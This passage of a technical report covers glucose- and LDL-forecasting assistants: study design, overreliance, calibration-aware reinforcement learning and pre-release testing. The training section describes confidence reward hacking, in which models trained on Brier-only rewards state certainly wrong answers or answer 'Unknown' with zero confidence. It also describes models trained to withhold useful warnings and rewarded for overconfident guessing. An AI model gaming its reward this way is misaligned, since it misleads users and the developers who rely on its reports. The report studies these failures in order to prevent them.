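The study of the second app, One Drop, covered many more people. Imrisek (2022), in *Effects of a Novel Blood Glucose Forecasting Feature on Glycemic Management*, analysed the records of 1,411 users with type 2 diabetes and raised glucose. When a user logged a reading, the app could forecast whether glucose would rise, fall or stay steady over the next one to eight hours, sometimes with a suggestion such as taking a walk. After 12 weeks, adjusting for several differences between the groups, average glucose was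 21.7 mg/dL lower in users who had received forecasts than in those who hadn't. Users who received forecasts also logged about 21 more readings over the first 11 weeks.

These figures can't show that the forecasts lowered anyone's glucose, because the company didn't assign forecasts at random and the groups were very different from the start.

| In the first week | Received forecasts (1,234 users) | No forecasts (177 users) |
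|---|---|---|
| Average glucose | 206 mg/dL | 256 mg/dL |
| Standard deviation of a user's readings | 44 mg/dL | 59 mg/dL |
| Years since diagnosis | 6.6 | 10.4 |
| Had logged insulin use | 6.2% | 14.1% |

Much of this came from the app's own rules. It gave no forecasts to people whose glucose was too erratic to predict or who had ever logged mealtime insulin. From August 2020 it also required a paid subscription, which came with access to health coaches. Some of the apparent benefit of forecasts could therefore come from coaching, or from the motivation of people willing to pay.

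Imrisek adjusted for all four differences in the table, but regression to the mean may make that adjustment insufficient. Suppose the forecasts do nothing and each group's average stays where it started. Compare two users, one from each group, who both averaged 230 mg/dL in the first week. The user with forecasts is 24 above that group's average and will tend to fall toward it, while the user without forecasts is 26 below the other group's average and will tend to rise. If 57% of each gap remains at week 12, their averages will be about 220 and 241. Comparing users with equal starting values would then make the forecasts appear to produce a reduction of about 21 mg/dL, close to the published result.

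The 57% figure is meant to reproduce that result. The other adjustments would remove some of the false effect, but the false effect would be larger if less than 57% of the gap remained.

The extra logging doesn't settle the matter either, because it accounted for only 2.5 of the 21.7 mg/dL in Imrisek's analysis. The averages also came from readings users chose to take, so someone who began testing more often before breakfast could lower their average without any change in their body. The analysis included only people who were still logging in week 12, and all its authors worked for the company. Imrisek acknowledges the risk of selection bias and calls for randomised studies. A company could run one by turning forecasts on for a random half of eligible users and giving everyone the same coaching and reading schedule.

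### When a forecast changes what it predicts

One Drop wanted its forecasts to help users change the outcome, and compared them to a car's collision-avoidance system, which gives the driver time to act (One Drop, 2019). If the app forecasts a rise in glucose and the user goes for a walk, glucose may stay level. The forecast would then look wrong because it helped the user prevent the rise.

Counts of hits and misses are harder to interpret when users act on the forecasts. Suppose an assistant gives a 60% chance of glucose going above 180 mg/dL after each of 100 lunches, and this is correct if the user stays at their desk. The user walks after half of the lunches, which cuts the chance to 30% for those lunches. Glucose then goes above 180 mg/dL after about 30 of the lunches without a walk and 15 of those with one, or 45 in all. The assistant appears to overstate the risk by 15 percentage points,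 although its warnings may have prevented about 15 high readings.

If the model were retrained on these results, it would learn to forecast 45% for such lunches. The user might then see less reason to walk, and the high readings would return. A developer could try to avoid this by checking only the lunches without a walk, but those lunches may not be typical, because people may walk on days when they feel well or have eaten less.

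Forecasts can also change behaviour for the worse. A user who sees that a meal will have only a minor effect may take a second helping. With question B, someone who reads that a diet is unlikely to help them may stop following it, and their next blood test will then seem to confirm the forecast.

An assistant can reduce confusion by stating the assumption behind its forecast: "If you stay at your desk, you have about a 60% chance of going above 180." It should save the forecast and record what the user did afterwards.

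A company could test whether the message itself helps by randomly withholding it after some lunches, with users' agreement and never when there is a risk of low glucose. If the message reduces the share of lunches followed by a high reading from 60% to 45%, about 170 lunches with it and 170 without would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One user would need almost a year to provide that much data, but 100 users could do it in a week.

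### Ways to reduce overreliance

Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which interrupting quick judgements reduced overreliance, even among people who don't enjoy analytical thinking. They also warn that such effects vary between tasks and users. Asking users for their own estimate before showing the forecast is one way to interrupt them. It also lets a developer measure reliance directly, using a quantity called the weight of advice:

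weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (forecast − first estimate).

If a user guesses 130 mg/dL, sees a forecast of 150 and settles on 145, they have moved 15 of the 20 mg/dL toward the forecast, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the user ignored the forecast, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

How much weight a user should give a forecast depends on how accurate it is compared with the user's own guess. Suppose the user's guesses are typically off by 40 mg/dL and the assistant's forecasts by 27, neither is consistently too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. The most accurate weighted average gives the forecast a weight of 40²/(40² + 27²), or 0.69, and is typically off by 22 mg/dL. The gain will usually be smaller in practice, because the user and the assistant are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

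The user's guess may also be poor. *Offline and online data assimilation for real-time blood glucose forecasting* (2017) describes a study in which people with diabetes and experienced diabetes educators tried to predict glucose readings and were often far off. But the user can contribute information the assistant lacks, such as a larger portion or the start of a cold. "Is anything different about this lunch?" may therefore be a better question than "What do you think your glucose will be?" It is also less tiring to answer every day.

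Another remedy is to show users how earlier forecasts turned out. The evidence is indirect. Steyvers and colleagues found that people can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by reading them, and a record of results gives them a better basis for judging. Some of Zhou and colleagues' participants also dismissed the risk cards because the examples didn't match their own experience with chatbots, which suggests that users' own results might persuade them more than a general warning.

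Even when a 90% range is correct, there is about a one-in-three chance that three or more of 20 lunch readings will fall outside it. A user who sees three misses may give up on a good forecast. The assistant should show the expected number beside the actual one: "17 of your last 20 readings were in the range. I'd expect about 18." It should also mark the lunches after which the user acted on a warning, so that a forecast doesn't count as wrong because a walk changed the reading.

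The last remedy is friction, a deliberate extra step before the user acts. Villavicencio and colleagues' results suggest that the step should be an outside check, because their diagram of the reasoning led people to check less. If a user is about to take insulin because of a forecast, the assistant could show this message:

> Please do a finger-prick test first, and follow your doctor's dosing plan. My forecasts were off by more than 25 mg/dL after 7 of your last 19 lunches.

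The extra step is justified when a mistake could cause dangerously low glucose. For a choice between two sandwiches, it would mostly annoy people, and users who have to dismiss a warning at every meal may stop reading the important ones. The step can also lead users to abandon sound forecasts, so a developer who adds it should count how often that happens as well as how often users avoid acting on bad forecasts. Low-glucose alerts should appear without the extra step because any delay is a risk.

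## Training an assistant to state its uncertainty honestly

An extra check can protect users from an overconfident forecast, but it would be better if the assistant didn't make one. The usual ways of training language models push them toward overconfidence, because a confident guess often scores higher than an admission of doubt.

### How training rewards confident guesses

After a language model learns to predict text, its developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model that imitates human raters' preferences. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this preference. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) cites an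 earlier study in which reward models favoured answers that stated high confidence.

For questions with a known answer, developers can grade without raters by giving 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 20% chance of guessing right then averages 0.2 points by guessing and gets 0 for "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that admitting ignorance is never the best choice under such grading. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks (standard tests of language models) they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts.

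Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the model's instructions, which would ask it to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If *t* is 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points. On average, a model with an 80% chance of being right would then lose 1 point by answering, while one with a 95% chance would gain half a point.

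*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on four leading models of late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. With the threshold at 75% or 90%, all four models would have scored higher by never answering. The researchers also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer seeking the highest accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1 point per mistake, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

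### Scoring rules that make honesty pay

A health forecast is rarely just right or wrong, so it needs a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they report the probability they actually believe. Suppose a user's glucose goes above 180 mg/dL after 60% of lunches like today's. The table shows how two scoring methods treat different stated probabilities, counting a reading above 180 as 1 and any other as 0. Lower scores are better.

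| Stated chance | Average squared error | Average distance from the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If a person's true chance of an event is 60%, the expected squared error, or Brier score, is lowest when the assistant states 60%. The expected absolute error is lowest when it states 100%, so a developer who used that measure would teach the assistant to exaggerate. If the true chance is *p* and the stated chance is *q*, the expected Brier score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and the second is the error due to chance, which no forecaster with the same information can remove.

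The Brier score also rewards an assistant for distinguishing riskier lunches from safer ones. Suppose half of the lunches carry a 90% chance of a high reading and the other half 30%. An assistant that said 60% every time would be perfectly calibrated and score 0.24, but one that gave each lunch its own probability would get a better score of 0.15.

For a range, a developer can use the interval score:

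interval score = width + (2/α) × the distance by which the outcome misses the range.

Here α is the share of misses allowed, so for a 90% range each mg/dL by which the reading falls outside the range adds 20 points to the score. Suppose the answer to question A is 150 mg/dL and the reading is 200. A range of 106–194 is 88 wide and misses by 6, so it scores 88 + 120, or 208. A range of 130–170 is 40 wide and misses by 30, so it scores 640. With a reading of 155, the narrow range would have scored better, 40 against 88. But if forecast errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 26.5 mg/dL, the wide range averages about 109 over many lunches and the narrow one about 178.

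With a penalty of 20, the assistant scores best on average by giving a range that leaves out 5% of readings on each side. Raising the top of the range by 1 mg/dL adds 1 point to every score but removes 20 points whenever the reading is above the new top. This lowers the average score as long as more than one reading in 20 falls above the top. The same reasoning applies at the bottom.

Some models instead give a probability for each of several bands of values. *GPU Forecasters* (2026), which predicts how much faster a program will run, compares two rewards for an eight-band forecast. The Brier score penalizes a confident forecast equally whether it is one band off or five. The continuous ranked probability score penalizes it by distance, 1/7 for one band and 5/7 for five. The second score suits glucose better, because if the reading is 190, a forecast of 160–180 is a much smaller mistake than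 one of 80–100.

### Rewarding an answer together with its confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the Brier score into the training of a language model. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has four steps:

1. The model reasons about a question in writing and gives an answer.
2. It analyses what might be wrong with the answer and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1.
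3. A program checks the answer and calculates the reward, *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
4. The training algorithm makes responses with higher rewards more likely.

An answer given with 90% confidence earns a reward of 0.99 if it is right and −0.81 if it is wrong. If the model honestly reports its chance *p* of being right, its expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which equals *p*². This increases with *p*, so training also rewards the model for finding better answers.

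If the reward were only the Brier part, the model could always get the best score, 0, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating zero confidence in it. For question A, it could forecast 900 mg/dL and give that forecast no chance of being right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained a small model on the Brier part alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero. Some of their models answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

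A milder version of this problem is harder to notice. When Tan and colleagues kept the reward for right answers but doubled the weight of the Brier term, giving up became the better strategy whenever the chance of being right was below 50%. In one dataset, accuracy fell from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With the original weights, accuracy barely changed.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions about short texts, some with the paragraphs needed to answer them removed, and separately on mathematics. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later tested the method on other models. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right. The number before each arrow is for a model trained with a right-or-wrong reward, and the number after it is for one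 trained with a calibration reward.

| Study, model and training subject | Calibration error | Accuracy | Calibration error on new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen 7B, text questions | 0.37 → 0.03 | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen 7B, mathematics | 0.26 → 0.10 | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B, mathematics, RLCR | 0.35 → 0.29 | 59.5% → 52.1% | 0.53 → 0.28 |
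| Lee and Lee, Llama 8B, mathematics, RL-ARC | 0.35 → 0.25 | 59.5% → 56.7% | 0.53 → 0.19 |

The gains carried over only partly to new subjects. After training on text questions, the model's stated confidence was still off by an average of 21 percentage points on six other datasets, compared with 40 points before training. Training that rewarded only correct answers had made the gap worse. Changing the instructions helped much less than changing the reward. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its gap on the original questions fell only from 37 to 34 points.

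The loss in accuracy seems to depend on the model. It was about one percentage point in the original study but more than seven for the Llama model. RL-ARC recovers much of the lost accuracy by having the model also state its confidence in its reasoning. When the answer is right, the model loses reward if this differs from its confidence in the answer. When the answer is wrong, the model loses more reward the more confidence it stated in its reasoning. These extra penalties slightly distort the incentive to be honest. If each had half the weight of the Brier part, a model that was right 60% of the time would get the highest average reward by stating about 54% confidence in its answers. Some of the reduction in overconfidence may therefore come from rewarding slight underconfidence.

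Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid the problem by having the model answer first and training only how it states its confidence in that answer. The reward is the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true outcome, so a wrong answer is penalized far more at 99% confidence than at 60%. On trivia questions, calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02, while accuracy stayed at 63%. On medical exam questions, which the training had not included, the error fell from 0.45 to 0.11, but it didn't improve on commonsense questions.

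Even the medical result is modest. Given one right and one wrong answer, the trained model was more confident in the right one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A user would therefore learn roughly how often the model is right, but little about which answers to doubt.

One successor, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026), trained a model to list three possible diagnoses for a patient, each with its own confidence. The lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate answers from a model trained to give one. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model. The lists may therefore be more useful to a doctor who can order tests than to a user who reads only the first diagnosis.

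### When the outcome depends on chance

Those experiments used questions with fixed answers. Glucose after lunch varies even when nothing in the record has changed, and a common training algorithm, GRPO, can produce poorly calibrated predictions for such outcomes. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a language model to predict whether disturbing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from real experiments. Calibration error was 0.29 with standard GRPO and fell to 0.04 when they removed one step from the algorithm, with almost the same accuracy.

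In GRPO, the model generates several forecasts for the same case. GRPO scores each forecast against the outcome and subtracts the group's average score. It then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, and this step causes the trouble. Suppose the true chance of high glucose is 70% and the model generates forecasts of 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows how strongly training with Brier scores would encourage two of these forecasts on average. A negative number means that training would discourage the forecast.

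| Forecast | Without division | With division |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | +0.02 | −0.56 |
| 90% | −0.02 | +0.40 |

When glucose goes high, all three forecasts score well and their scores are close together, so dividing by their spread magnifies the small differences between them. When glucose stays normal, the scores are far apart, and the division shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. Training therefore rewards the 90% forecast and penalizes the honest one. A developer who trains on health outcomes should remove the division or use an algorithm that doesn't have it.

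Language models can learn from the outcomes of real events. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used more than 2,100 settled questions from the prediction market Polymarket to train a model that searches the web before forecasting. Calibration improved by 30–40% with a Brier reward. Training for too long can undo such gains. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that forecasts can drift toward 0% or 100% after many passes through the same outcomes, and suggests stopping early.

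### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A model can have useful information about its own uncertainty and still sound equally sure of everything. *MetaFaith* (2025) compares how decisive models' wording is with their internal uncertainty, and finds a poor match across many models and tasks. Its remedy, which is applied while the model is answering and needs no retraining, improved the match by up to 61%. In 83% of human comparisons, people preferred the resulting answers to those produced by simply asking the model to express uncertainty.

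Matching an assistant's wording to its internal confidence doesn't make that confidence correct. If a model assigns a 90% probability to forecasts that come true 60% of the time, wording that matches the 90% will sound far too certain. A developer therefore has to calibrate the model's probabilities before matching the wording to them.

How listeners interpret the assistant's words also matters. Bani-Harouni and colleagues describe LACIE, a method in which one model answers and another, acting as a listener, judges how confident the answer sounds. Training rewards the first model when its right answers sound confident to the listener and its wrong answers sound unsure. This could help with phrases such as "I'm fairly sure", but a health-forecasting assistant can avoid much of the difficulty by giving the probability as a number.

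### A training loop for health forecasts

*Future-as-Label* (2026) turns the passage of time into training data: a model makes a forecast, the event happens, and the result provides the score. For question A, a developer could do this as follows:

1. When the user asks, save the forecast, its range, the model version and all the data available at that moment. Save any assumption too, such as no walk after lunch.
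2. Take the sensor reading at a time chosen in advance, such as 60 minutes after the first bite.
3. Calculate the interval score.
4. After collecting many scored forecasts, update the model and test it on later lunches before releasing it.

The developer can also have the assistant make forecasts for past lunches, which avoids waiting for results. The developer must hide everything recorded after the point each forecast is made from, just as Afifi and colleagues had to block web pages published after each question's cutoff date.

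Results for Question B take much longer to arrive. By the time of the next blood test, the developer may have replaced the model that made the forecast. Training the assistant to forecast past blood tests helps if the records also show what people ate. The developer could also train it on daily glucose forecasts and hope that it becomes more honest about LDL too. The partial transfer between subjects in the earlier experiments suggests that this would help somewhat, but the developer would still need LDL results to check.

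Missing follow-up tests can bias the results. Suppose 1,000 people start a diet and 600 keep to it. LDL falls by at least 10 mg/dL in 60% of those 600 and in 25% of the others, or 46% overall. If 90% of the people who kept to the diet take a second test but only 30% of the others do, the company will see a success rate of 54%. Training on those results would make the assistant overestimate the chance of success.

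A developer can correct for this by giving more weight to the results of people who were unlikely to return. Here, each person who kept to the diet would count 1/0.9 times and each of the others 1/0.3 times, which brings the rate back to 46%. The correction works only if the people who return resemble those in the same group who don't, so it fails if people skip the test because they feel ill and the assistant has no record of the illness.

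Noisy measurements cause a different problem, because the assistant learns to predict the measurement rather than the person's actual state. Suppose glucose goes above 180 mg/dL after 30% of lunches, but the sensor misclassifies 10% of the lunches above that level and 10% of the rest. It will show high glucose after 34% of lunches, and a proper scoring rule will teach the assistant to say 34%. No reward can correct this without some blood measurements for comparison.

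When users act on a forecast, they change its score. *Future-as-Label* assumes that outcomes are independent of the model, which isn't true when a warning prompts a user to take a walk. Suppose a user has a 90% chance of high glucose and a warning would cut it to 50%. An honest forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09 without the warning but at best 0.25 with it, even if the forecast accounts for the walk (lower is better). Rewarding only accuracy would therefore train the assistant to withhold useful warnings. The simplest way to prevent this is to train on forecasts that users never saw, such as those the company withholds at random to test whether its warnings help.

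"What if" questions have no observed answer to score against, but a developer can construct a substitute from a randomised trial. If a coin toss decides who gets the diet, the developer can double every participant's change in LDL and reverse the sign for those in the control group. A dieter whose LDL falls by 20 mg/dL gets a label of −40, and a control participant whose LDL falls by 5 mg/dL gets +10. The two labels average −15, which is the difference between the two participants' changes.

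Scoring forecasts by their squared distance from these labels rewards predicting the correct average effect for people with the same recorded traits. But the labels are noisy. In the illustrative trial with an average effect of −12 mg/dL, their standard deviation would be about 36 mg/dL, while true responses vary by only about 8 mg/dL, so a developer would need thousands of participants to learn much about who responds better. Even then, the developer could not use the labels to test a predicted range for one person's response.

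### Whether the language model should set the range

A developer has to decide whether the language model should estimate the range itself or report one from a separate statistical model. A language model can use information that doesn't fit into a fixed form, such as a message that the user has a cold. Estimating its own confidence also seems to help with unfamiliar questions. In Bani-Harouni and colleagues' study, a separate confidence estimator had a slightly lower error than the trained language model on trivia (0.019 compared with 0.023), but the estimator's error was higher on medical questions (0.21 compared with 0.11).

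Those comparisons concern whether an answer is right, and researchers have tested numerical forecasts less. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) has a model make several predictions and uses their spread as the uncertainty. Training on the whole set of predictions made the spread match the errors better than conventional training did, but the researchers still rescaled the spread before checking their 90% ranges. *From Critic to Confidence* (2026) takes its confidence from the critic, a part of the training system that learns to predict how accurate a forecast will be.

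For question A, a separate model is the safer choice. It can use past errors to set a range with known average coverage, and the developer can update it without retraining the language model. Training the language model to report this range is also much easier than training it to generate one, because a program can check whether the reply contains both ends of the range and the right percentage without waiting for the outcome.

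Google used a similar division of labour in its Fitbit Insights explorer, which more than 13,000 people tried. *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues, 2025) describes how analysis tools and code calculated the statistics and a language model then explained them. In an expanded version, if the data were missing or too sparse, the assistant told the user why it couldn't answer and what it could do instead.

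The language model can still contribute information from the user. If the user mentions a cold, for example, it could pass that information to the statistical model or propose a wider range. The developer should save both the original and adjusted ranges, and keep allowing adjustments only if they improve the interval score.

### Written principles and rubrics

Developers also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. Anthropic, in its constitution for Claude, asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. OpenAI ranks a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, according to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. The ranking doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so it doesn't settle whether a model should answer when it is 70% sure. It is also hard to apply to a predicted range such as 100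 to 200 mg/dL, because one reading can't show whether the range was right or wrong.

Winslow and colleagues base their framework on five principles: safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. A rubric turns such principles into items that people or another language model can score. In their framework, general raters, clinical specialists and automated raters assess the answers, and other testers try to provoke unsafe answers.

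Rubrics have an advantage over outcomes when training on questions that take a long time to resolve. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) points out that outcome rewards arrive late and can reward a lucky guess, while a rubric can give immediate feedback on the reasoning. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that rewarding a model for a single outcome can teach it to rationalise what happened. For question B, a rubric could immediately reward an assistant for noticing that the user started a statin last week.

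A rubric that rewards hedging can teach an assistant to use cautious words without learning when they apply. Suppose an assistant makes 100 glucose forecasts, half of them usually within 15 mg/dL of the measured value and half often off by 60. If the rubric gives a point for mentioning uncertainty, the assistant can get full marks by adding "this could vary" to all 100. The user still can't tell the good forecasts from the poor ones. If raters prefer confident answers instead, the assistant will drop the phrase from all 100, which is no more informative.

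A developer can prevent this by tying rubric items to the saved forecast:

| Item that a stock phrase can satisfy | Item that depends on the forecast |
|---|---|
| Mentions uncertainty | Gives both ends of the saved range and its percentage |
| Notes that everyone is different | Identifies whose results the forecast is based on |
| Recommends talking to a doctor | Names a measurement that would narrow this range |
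| Includes a safety warning | Starts with the risk of low glucose if it is above the user's threshold |

The rubric should also penalize doubt that the forecast doesn't justify. If the whole forecast range is below 180 mg/dL, an assistant that says "you might go above 180" should lose as many points as one that promises a normal reading when the range extends to 200.

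## Checking an assistant before and after release

A rubric can confirm that a reply states the saved range correctly, but someone still has to check whether the range was right. Published benchmarks help little with this because they mostly test what a model can infer from data the user already has.

### What existing benchmarks measure

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) reviewed eight benchmarks that test how well language models answer questions about people's own health data. It collected 53,587 test questions from the six benchmarks with public data and relied on published descriptions of the other two. It sorted the questions into six types, none of which is forecasting. In its breakdown of 27,801 questions, 99.5% required analyzing existing records, such as yesterday's step count, and only 0.2% were about problems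 with the data.

The review lists scoring criteria for the four benchmarks that other researchers can reuse. These include accuracy, safety and clarity but not uncertainty. The list's broad labels may hide some relevant criteria, because one of the four, HealthBench, does score how models handle uncertainty. The review doesn't count how many of the eight benchmarks score uncertainty, and nothing in it suggests that any of them compares a stated range with a later measurement.

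OpenAI created HealthBench with 262 physicians, according to *MoveBench* (2026). HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, and physicians wrote criteria for grading the reply to each one. One of its seven themes is "responding under uncertainty", which *Medmarks* (2026) describes as recognising when information is incomplete and hedging appropriately. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and none includes a later result, such as a blood test, to compare with a forecast. A grader can therefore reward a sensible caveat but can't check whether a model's 90% ranges contain 90% of outcomes.

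A newer version, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases drawn from 15,079 conversations with clinicians (*MDIA*, 2026). Its score adjusts for length because longer answers can influence automated graders (*InclusionMed*, 2026). The tracking site LLM Reference lists a score of 60.5 out of 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and warns that Anthropic's published scores aren't comparable. This score doesn't show how well the model handles uncertainty. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) credits another model, GPT-5.5 Instant, with explaining uncertainty better, but a model can explain uncertainty clearly and still make poor forecasts. *MDIA* points out a possible conflict of interest when a company that sells models provides the benchmark.

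*WearableQA* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used real records instead. It has 4,084 multiple-choice questions about 200 people, each with up to 500 days of wearable data. Random guessing would score 10%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 72.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 60.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.2%, or 71.3% when it could run Python code. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which would probably score higher.

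Each question has one right answer, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases. For questions about patterns in a person's data, the pattern had to reappear in at least 80% of 30 random resamples of that person's days. This makes the grading reliable but removes many of the cases where an assistant should express doubt. When the researchers withheld the long-term history, Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on questions that needed it fell from 75.9% to 39.8%. The model still had to pick one of ten answers and got no credit for recognising that the history was missing.

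Google's RubricsTree grades open-ended answers against more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, which experts developed using 4,000 real queries (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its agreement with a panel of six experts was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. An earlier automated grader by Winslow and colleagues scored 0.43.

The researchers also checked whether grades fell when the assistant worked from bad information. When the health data were false, RubricsTree lowered the grade in at least 97% of cases in every question category, while the earlier grader did so in 49% to 58%. When data were missing, the earlier grader gave higher grades on average.

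These results show that the grader detects poor inputs, but not that the assistant does. A lower grade counts as a success for the grader even if the assistant honestly declined to answer because data were missing. Under the grading instructions, a disclaimer alone shouldn't earn an answer a high score. But the paper doesn't include the full list of criteria, so outsiders can't see how many concern uncertainty.

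*AutoHealth* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to scoring numerical uncertainty. The study had AI agents build prediction models for 17 health tasks, then scored the models' predictions and uncertainty estimates with equal weight. AutoHealth's agents produced both for all 17 tasks, while two rival systems produced no uncertainty estimates. In a respiratory disease task, excluding the most uncertain 20% of cases raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.84 to 0.93. But the only task labelled as forecasting concerns COVID-19 case numbers, and the benchmark doesn't test what an assistant tells a user.

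### A test procedure before release

Most of the following tests compare an assistant's answers with one another, so a developer can run them on stored records and find faults without waiting for outcomes or knowing the right answers.

| Test | Input | Expected result | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same question and data in 30 new conversations | Almost the same forecast and range every time | The forecast or either end of the range moves by more than a few mg/dL |
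| Shorter history | The same lunch, with half of the earlier lunches deleted | A wider range if few lunches remain, and a correct count of them | Ranges get narrower on average, or the reply counts deleted lunches |
| New device | A record that switches to a new sensor brand and reads 16 mg/dL higher from that day | The assistant points out the switch and treats the two periods separately | It tells the user that their glucose has risen |
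| Faulty reading | One reading of 300 mg/dL between readings of 110 and 112, five minutes apart | The assistant questions the reading, and the forecast barely changes | It reports a spike or bases the forecast on it |
| Reversed diet | A switch from butter to olive oil, then from olive oil to butter | Predicted LDL falls in one case and rises in the other | It moves in the same direction both times |
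| Pressure | "Just give me one number" or "Tell me it'll be fine", with no new facts | The underlying forecast and range stay the same | The forecast becomes more reassuring or the range shrinks |
| Reader's estimate | 100 likely users read a reply and estimate the chance of going above 180 mg/dL | Their estimates are close to the assistant's own probability | Most readers guess much too high or too low |

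If one conversation in ten produces a very different answer, repeating the question in 30 conversations gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one such answer, compared with 65% for ten conversations. This repetition would have revealed the changing grades in the Washington Post test.

A developer can test an assistant by deleting some of a user's past lunches and checking how much the predicted glucose range widens. How much it should widen depends on how many lunches remain. Suppose the user's readings after similar lunches follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 25 mg/dL both before and after the deletion. Allowing for uncertainty about the average and the spread, a 90% range is about ±58 mg/dL with five lunches, ±48 with ten, and ±42 with either 50 or 100. Cutting ten lunches to five should therefore widen the range by about a fifth, while cutting 100 to 50 should make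 almost no difference. One user's range may narrow if the deleted lunches were unusual, so the developer should average the results over many users.

**New devices and faulty readings.** Mirhosseini and Sefidgar found that existing benchmarks don't test whether a model notices a change in how the data were produced. *HiMe* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for wearable data that people can run on their own computers. The researchers inserted 47 anomalies into recorded data and had four small models check the data at regular intervals. The models found between 0% and 69% of the anomalies.

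The developer should also test the unaltered records, because an assistant that questioned every reading would find every fault in the altered ones. A sudden reading of 45 mg/dL needs a separate test. It may be a sensor error, but the assistant should still tell the user to check their glucose immediately.

**Reversed diet.** This test checks for the fault found in the intensive-care model TWICE, which predicted similar effects from opposite treatments. Passing it is only weak evidence that the assistant uses the person's data, because a language model may already know that butter tends to raise LDL. In Lee and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 correctly judged 63% of relationships that general knowledge could predict, such as the one between steps and calories burned, but only 15% of equally strong relationships that it had to find in the person's own data. A developer can also replace the user's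 LDL record with someone else's. If the predicted LDL level stays the same, the assistant isn't using the record.

All the reusable benchmarks in the review grade a single reply, so they can't test whether a model gives in when the user insists. Longer conversations can also reveal other errors. When Liu and colleagues tested conversations with five user messages, Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 98% of the individual tasks, but only 37% of the conversations had no errors, counting errors in choosing which part of the system should handle a request.

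If a user wants one number, the assistant can say "about 150", but it should give the range again if the user is about to take insulin. The developer should also test a message with new information that should change the forecast, such as "I'm having a second helping." This would detect an assistant that passes the pressure test by never changing its forecast.

Suppose a reply forecasts 150 mg/dL, with a 90% chance that the value falls between 100 and 200. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance of going above 180 is about 16%. If 100 readers estimate that chance at 35% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the margin of error on the average is only about 4 points, so the reply clearly makes the risk seem too high. The developer should also look at the individual answers, because an average of 16% could come from half the readers saying 2% and half saying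 30%.

### Auditing forecasts against outcomes

An assistant can pass all these tests and still make poor forecasts. An outcome audit checks the forecasts themselves:

1. Save each forecast and range before anyone knows the outcome, and don't edit them afterwards. Choose the groups, forecast horizons and baselines at the same time, so that nobody can pick the most flattering comparison later.
2. Take each measurement at the planned time, and count the ones that are missing.
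3. Calculate the coverage, the average width of the ranges and the interval score.
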